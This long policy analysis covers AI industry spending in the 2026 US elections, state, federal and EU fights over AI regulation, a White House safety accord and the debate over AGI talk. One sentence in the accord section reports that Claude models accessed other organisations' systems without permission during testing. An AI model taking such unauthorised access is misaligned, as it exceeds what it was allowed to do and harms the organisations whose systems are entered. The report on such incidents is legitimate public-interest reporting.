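The first results, in early March, were good for Leading the Future. Public First did less well, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who finished the night only about 1,000 votes ahead and went on to win. Three candidates Public First supported in Texas went to runoffs.

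In the Illinois Democratic primaries two weeks later, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). More than half of this was crypto money spent against one Senate candidate, Juliana Stratton. Leading the Future had a more even record, spending $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won.

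### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had written a New York AI safety bill, ran in the primary, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him.

By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had just responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March both sides claimed to be ahead. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll for Public First Action that put Bores on 20%, one point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. The lead was small and one side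 paid for the poll, so the poll is weak evidence that Bores was ahead.

Spending then rose sharply. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in the primaries. Counts that include other groups are higher. Rogelberg reports $27 million, and a public-radio report carried by WYSU (2026) gives over $29 million from AI and technology groups.

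Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher, but the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI bill and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

After Bores lost, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin, a critic of the network, took this restraint as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Calvin thought a backlash against the attacks had carried Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served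 to elevate the issue of AI".

Public First had also failed. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation.

All of these readings depend on a guess about how Bores would have done without AI money. The attacks may have cost him votes or made a little-known assemblyman famous. Public First spent about 1.6 times as much helping him as Leading the Future spent hurting him, so if a dollar spent for him had as much effect as a dollar spent against him, AI money helped him on balance and he still lost. But the attacks began earlier, when fewer voters had made up their minds.

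Leading the Future therefore got little for its $8.2 million, even if its advertisements decided the race. Lasher will probably vote the same way on AI as Bores would have. But supporters of regulation lost a candidate who knew the subject well and might have spent much of his time on it, which can matter more than one vote.

### The November results

Many reports of the results combine AI and crypto money. The two industries share some donors and methods, but they want different laws. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of a combined $250 million to crypto.

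Combining crypto and AI spending makes the amount AI groups spent on losing races look much larger than it was. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, listed 12 competitive races with a declared winner. The two industries' side had lost nine of them, and the industries had spent $74.7 million on those nine. Crypto groups spent $64 million of that in one race, trying unsuccessfully to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. AI groups spent about $8 million across six of the nine, including some money in the primaries.

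These are the nine races on White's list that involved AI money:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
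| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 on the side of Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
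| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers fund, wants stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost a seat that Republicans had held, but $81,000 of spending is too little to support much of a conclusion.

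The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But most of the Republicans that either side of the AI industry backed in close races lost, including Public First's own candidate in Alabama.

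Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped found the network, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why a win rate misleads

Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of 92%. It could have achieved this rate even if its spending had no influence on the results.

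White sorted the races by how close they were. In the 74 where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, the candidate always won. In the 18 competitive races, Fairshake's side won 10. (That makes 92 races, one fewer than Fairshake counted.)

Anyone who gave one dollar to each of the 74 favourites would have the same perfect record. Fairshake could also have raised its win rate by backing more favourites. Adding another 100 in safe seats would have increased the rate on White's count from 91% to 96% without changing who sat in Congress.

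The competitive races are more informative, but 10 wins out of 18 is about what we would expect if the money had no effect. If each race were an even contest, chance would produce 10 or more wins about 41% of the time.

The spending may still have helped. Suppose Fairshake had picked 18 races in which its candidates each had a 40% chance of winning, and its spending raised this to 50%. It would win nine on average, which looks like luck, but without the spending it would have won about seven. To tell whether the spending helped, we would need to know each candidate's chances beforehand.

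Counting dollars instead of races can let a single state dominate the result. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates, and most of that half went to Ohio. If a few points of the vote there had gone the other way, the same strategy would have looked very successful.

These objections apply equally to the claim that AI money failed. A defeat in a close race doesn't show that the advertisements changed no votes.

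### Why so little money went to contested seats

By 26 October, only about 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records and independent race ratings. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of the general election total, with less than a third of that going to competitive races, even though it had reported $34 million in the bank.

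The final share was probably somewhat higher than 5%, because Leading the Future's general election spending reached about $10 million and the group kept supporting Graham. The networks also spent on close contests in the primaries, where most of their money went to races whose outcome was in doubt. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

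Sledge says this was because the networks had discovered how much voters disliked AI. Sledge cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, which competes with Leading the Future, commissioned the poll. Few voters will look up where the money came from, so the damage to a candidate also depends on whether an opponent tells them, as Andrews did in South Carolina.

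Another explanation is that the networks never needed close races. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the aim might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. Leading the Future spent about $1 million each on Representatives Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, who both hold safe Democratic seats in New York. That money can't change who wins, but it might affect whose calls a member returns. If this was the purpose, the election results don't show whether the spending worked.

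Both explanations could be true. A network that had always planned to help safe incumbents would have had even more reason to stick to them once AI became unpopular.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay. In its complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, Campaign Legal Center alleges that Leading the Future's two main spending arms, Think Big and American Mission, concealed whom they were paying. Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its money to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission paid about 94% of its money to another, Summit Ridge Media Group.

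Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both give addresses at mail centres in Nevada, and neither has a website. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for an unusually wide range of work. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge covered television and digital advertisements, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies are extensions of the super PACs and pass the money on, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

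By late October more than $30 million had gone through the two companies, according to Sledge. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that the real suppliers may not want their names in public filings.

Leading the Future says its methods are legal. A super PAC can lawfully hire one firm that then hires others, so the case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are independent businesses. Nobody has ruled on that, and in October the FEC had too few members to act on complaints. A disclosure rule is weaker if the regulator can't enforce it before the election.

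### The Democratic wave

Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). This makes it much harder to tell what effect the AI money had, because most of the candidates it backed in close November races were Republicans.

The Republican lost 11 of White's 12 competitive races, and Nebraska was the only exception. Someone who knew nothing about AI or crypto money could have called those 11 correctly by predicting that every Republican would lose, so differences in spending can account for very little of the variation in results.

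The wave also makes it hard to interpret the best result for supporters of regulation, the defeat of a Republican whom Public First opposed in Colorado. The Republican it supported in Alabama lost too, and neither result is much evidence of whether voters want AI safety laws.

According to Chow, though, anger about data centres helped Democrats win, so the wave may have been partly due to AI. If AI's unpopularity hurt Republicans, it also helped defeat the industry's candidates, and an analysis that subtracted the whole national swing would hide this.

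It would be better to compare the results of Republicans backed by AI money with those of Republicans in similar seats who weren't. Even that comparison could mislead if super PACs spend most on allies who are already at risk of losing, as Leading the Future may have done with Graham.

### Deterrence

The networks may care less about who wins a seat than about what other politicians learn from the race. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future is warning legislators that they will become targets if they push for AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First is telling legislators who push for regulation that they will have help.

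If the threat of election spending deters politicians, the ones it deters will not appear in the spending data. A state legislator who drops an AI bill after watching what happened to Bores costs the industry nothing. No report will record the decision, and the legislator may give another reason for it or not fully know the reason. Nobody has to contact the legislator for this to happen, just as nobody had to contact the councillors of Gary, who left air pollution alone for years.

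Some signs suggest that the threat was not very effective in 2026. Sledge noticed candidates in the general election competing to appear more favourable to AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, kept speaking out on AI safety and won a race for Utah's state Senate. Lasher did not abandon his position either. But these examples leave out anyone who was frightened into silence. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators with ambitions for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025 than colleagues who planned to stay in their current seats.

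Deterrence also depends on reputation, which the results may have damaged. White thinks that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that Brown's return gives them less to fear. Leading the Future has never had a victory as famous as Fairshake's over Brown in 2024. Its closest equivalent is the defeat of Bores, but a legislator who studied that race closely would see that writing an AI bill had brought him over $8 million in attacks and considerably more in support. That support will last only as long as Public First's donors, most of whom are anonymous, keep paying for it.

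## What happened to AI laws that companies fought over

Comparing what companies asked for with what governments adopted is one way to judge whether their spending on lobbyists and elections works. But each result may also have other causes, such as a governor's own reasons for vetoing a bill.

### California's two safety bills

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took about 10^26 calculations to train, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explained. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

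OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes. In August 2024 the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs but still found parts "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

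California's legislature passed SB 1047 overwhelmingly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to make sure the most powerful models are safe while companies are developing them, because it can't enforce limits on what users later do with them.

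Newsom's argument looks weaker because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall only on large companies with very large models. If small models had been his main worry, he would have had the same reason to veto that bill. The two bills differ more in how much they require than in whom they cover. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Newsom also thought SB 1047's "stringent" requirements could burden California's leading AI companies.

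A governor can worry about that without being lobbied, because those companies pay taxes and employ people in the state. A veto was also politically easier for Newsom because several prominent California Democrats in Congress had criticised the bill (The Hill). He did not accept the industry's whole case, since he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act (Legal Dive).

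After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models. Their report recommended more disclosure by developers, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue reports on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). It doesn't require safety tests, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

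Most AI companies opposed SB 53 at first, publicly or privately, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. Anthropic endorsed it after weeks of negotiation over the wording. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California regulates best when its rules complement federal and international ones. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association attacked the bill, though Meta signalled mild support (NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*). Shortly before the final votes, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that would have started in 2030.

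Accounts differ sharply on who won the fight over SB 53. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, pointed out that it had weaker enforcement than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier after heavy lobbying. But GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest companies had spent millions on a last attempt to stop SB 53. Both accounts can be right if most companies preferred no law to a disclosure law, and a disclosure law to SB 1047. They lost the fight over SB 53, but they had much less to lose because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047.

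### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future later spent millions to keep one of the bill's two sponsors, Alex Bores, out of Congress. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and universities, advertised against it.

Hochul first proposed replacing almost the whole text with the language of SB 53. After negotiations she signed the bill in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it early the next year. These were the main changes:

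| | As the legislature passed it | After the deal with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban, but developers must publish how they assess and manage the risk |
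| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

The largest loss for supporters was the ban on releasing dangerous models, because it was the only part that could have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do. The revenue test also matters, because a start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training a model and still avoid the main duties if it had sold almost nothing.

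Supporters kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and gained a staffed office to supervise the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

Hochul had a reasonable motive for copying California even if nobody had lobbied her. Nearly identical laws in two large states are easier for companies to obey and harder for critics to call a patchwork. Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Hochul also cut the fines to a tenth of what the legislature had approved. She may have been matching California's $1 million maximum, or the companies may have asked for the cut.

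### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

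That margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, also voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed. But the companies clearly lost. They faced 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations. Many Republicans also dislike federal interference with the states, which makes preemption unusually hard for an industry to get from them.

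That autumn, Republican leaders were "again shopping" language to block the laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but left it out in December because it lacked support.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement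 that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they don't fully explain it. Governor Jared Polis had misgivings when he signed the original, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

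In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a compromise draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

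Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and set rules for people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law that protects people more than federal law does.

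A federal floor would give companies little of what they wanted from preemption, since California and New York could keep adding stricter rules. Leading the Future wants uniform, light rules, which would require a federal ceiling that states couldn't exceed. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither, even though companies that oppose state AI laws have had the president's support for nearly two years. Democrats take control of the House in January.

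### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. When legislators tried to add them, OpenAI lobbied against counting them as high-risk, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation.

The final law, which negotiators agreed on that December, doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, so OpenAI got what it asked for on that point. But instead of leaving developers of these models to regulate themselves, the law requires them all to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took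 more than 10^25 calculations to train.

The arrival of ChatGPT probably explains more of this than lobbying does. Parliament would have struggled to pass an AI law that ignored such a widely discussed product. France and Germany had young AI companies of their own, and their resistance may have been ordinary industrial policy.

Companies did better after the law was in force. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the member states agreed on one in May 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

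The delay also had a practical cause. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were badly late, and several countries had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems might have justified some delay even if no company had objected. The Commission had also become worried about Europe's weak growth, and the Trump administration was pressing it to loosen its technology rules.

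Frontier AI companies gained less from the delay than banks, employers and manufacturers did, because it left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed a voluntary code on how to meet those duties, but Meta refused.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced AI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, contrasted the order with the EU's binding rules. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but said the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases.

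By September, pressure for stronger measures was growing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. According to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026), Altman and Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger.

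On 29 September Trump and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, held a lunch at the White House. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, obtained the list of people who had accepted. Apart from the two hosts, they name 29 guests, of whom ten were officials and 19 came from companies and investment firms:

- The government's guests included Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national intelligence director Jay Clayton.
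- From the frontier AI companies came Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.
- Huang, Lisa Su of AMD, Hock Tan of Broadcom and Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron represented the chip makers.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, as were Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir and the heads of ServiceNow, Palo Alto Networks and Exiger.
- The investors were Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

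Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, while Brockman and Amodei sat near the far end of the table, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (汤, 2026, *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*). The seating plan is poor evidence of influence, since Amodei had dined privately with Trump two days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*).

Altman was absent because OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference in San Francisco that day. Apple had no one there and, according to the ifeng account, was not invited. The guest list included no Democrats, state officials, trade unionists, academics or consumer groups, any of whom might have asked who would check whether the companies kept their promises.

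Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for their companies: Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump now uses for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer to superintelligence in the usual sense. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

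1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
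4. An independent committee of the company's board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to Kinnard, Trump said the executives had agreed at the lunch to make data centres more popular by giving money to local schools or reducing energy costs.

The accord asks for more than California's SB 53, which requires neither an outside auditor nor a board committee. But California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53, and nobody can sue one for breaking the accord. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new regulatory requirements, has no deadlines or penalties, and doesn't make companies publish what the auditors find. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might be liable for the false claim under existing law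 on deceptive practices, but not for lacking the controls.

According to the accord, turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Huang and Zuckerberg wanted self-regulation, but Amodei and Altman had said in the preceding weeks that they wanted more government oversight. Trump had his own reasons to choose self-regulation. He had called warnings about AI destroying humanity a hoax, and he believed regulation would let China catch up.

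### When the government acted against AI companies

The same administration has also been harsh to some AI companies. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of military contracts. It had previously used that label only for companies linked to foreign rivals. OpenAI soon agreed to supply its own models to the Pentagon.

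Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

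The dispute shows that a company worth over a trillion dollars can lose badly to the government. But it is poor evidence that the government can protect the public from AI companies, since Anthropic was the side asking for limits on how people use AI. A rival also gained from Anthropic's defeat. Four days after the company lost in the appeals court, Amodei was at the White House to sign the accord.

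Chip makers had a setback on 19 November, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they could not import. Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses that access entirely.

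The rule threatens sales for Nvidia, whose chief executive had sat next to the president seven weeks earlier. The obvious explanation for the rule is fear of China. As with earlier export controls, Nvidia loses, and Anthropic and other American developers that compete with Moonshot stand to gain.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

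A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Politics may have played a part in Anthropic's case, given its quarrel with the Pentagon. That explanation is less convincing for OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC. The investigation is also odd because, in the same year, the FTC has used its proposed statement on state laws to try to weaken AI regulation that would cover both companies.

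### Counting wins and losses

In the table below, a win means the companies that lobbied got most of what they wanted, and a loss means they didn't. In a mixed case, they got part of it. In a split case, major AI companies wanted different things.

| Case | Outcome | Score for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed after most of the largest developers opposed it | Win |
| SB 53 | Became law with Anthropic's support, over trade groups' objections | Split |
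| RAISE Act | Became law, without the ban on dangerous releases and with much lower fines | Mixed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Failed twice in Congress | Loss |
| Executive order on state AI laws | Threatens states but repeals nothing | Mixed |
| Colorado AI Act | Replaced by a weaker law | Win |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding, but lighter than those for high-risk systems | Mixed |
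| EU rules on high-risk systems | Delayed by at least a year | Win |
| White House accord | Voluntary, though two signatories had called for more oversight | Split |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | One designation struck down, the other upheld | Loss |
| Chip rule | Hurts Nvidia, helps American developers | Split |
| FRONTIER Act and FTC investigation | Undecided | None yet |

The industry's three wins and two losses may understate its influence, because the count includes only fights that somebody started. It leaves out any bill that politicians avoided because they expected companies to object, as happened with air pollution in Gary.

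Votes and vetoes don't show how many bills legislators dropped for fear of AI companies. Suppose legislators think of 20 bills that the companies would dislike. They drop 12 and introduce eight, and the companies defeat four. A count of votes and vetoes would show the companies winning half the time, regardless of why the 12 were dropped. If legislators dropped all 12 for fear of the companies, the companies stopped 16 out of 20, or 80%. If legislators dropped only three for that reason and the other nine because they were bad ideas, the companies stopped seven of the remaining 11, or 64%.

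Expected opposition can also change a bill before it is introduced. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing what Newsom had refused to sign, so a score that counts changes from the text he introduced leaves out the concessions he had already made.

The count can also be biased in the other direction. Companies would presumably like complete immunity from lawsuits over their models, but they rarely ask for it because no legislature would agree. The count leaves out defeats like this too, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the victories it leaves out.

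Some evidence on abandoned bills exists. Montana and Nevada publish lists of the bills that legislators have asked staff to draft, including those that were never introduced. A researcher could compare how often legislators abandon AI bills with how often they abandon bills on other subjects, and then ask them why.

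## Whether talk of AGI helps or hurts the industry

Critics who say that vested interests distort AI policy disagree about how. Some argue that talk of AGI attracts investment, flatters the companies and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others argue that companies gain when people ignore AGI or laugh at it, because a public that took it seriously would demand limits. The first argument suggests that politicians should talk less about AGI, and the second that they should talk about it much more.

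### The distraction argument

The distraction argument needs four premises:

1. Companies make money from the belief that AGI is close.
2. Legislators who worry about AGI do less about discrimination, copyright or the power of large companies.
3. Rules aimed at AGI cost the companies less than rules aimed at the products they sell now.
4. AGI is too unlikely or too distant to deserve so much attention.

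Companies probably make money from the belief that AGI is close. The AI Now Institute points out that they make this prospect central to their pitch to investors, and a valuation of over $1 trillion is easier to justify if much more capable AI is on the way. People can also use the promise of AGI to excuse the climate impact of data centres. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has suggested that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. The institute objects that this treats climate change as a technical problem, when much of the difficulty is getting governments to cooperate.

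Salvaggio uses the term "generality debt" for this habit of putting off hard decisions in the hope that a future system will make them. He also complains that trade unions have had little say in the pursuit of AGI, although most versions of it would transform work. Nurses are among the experts when the subject is AI in hospitals, but when the subject is AGI, the experts are the people who build AI.

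Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI a myth. He thinks "AI" covers many different uses of computing, and that governments should regulate each one according to what it does.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for AlgorithmWatch, explains why concern about AGI might displace all other concerns. Some philosophers and donors compare risks by multiplying the probability of a harm by the number of people it would affect, including people not yet born. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, which outweighs most things a government could do about biased hiring software. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are guesses and that a violation of someone's rights can't be counted in such a sum.

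They add that this way of thinking has financial backing. Coefficient Giving, then known as Open Philanthropy, had put $336 million into AI safety research, and one of its fellows went to work for Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. People worried about long-term risks therefore had access to an important office, but this isn't evidence that Heinrich neglected other issues because of it.

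### Would rules aimed at AGI be cheap for companies?

The online essay *AGI Hype* sets out the industry's incentives in four cases:

| | Laws target current AI | Laws target AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on industry unclear | Effect on industry unclear |
| AGI doesn't arrive | Bad for industry, because the laws restrict its products | Good for industry, because its products face few rules |

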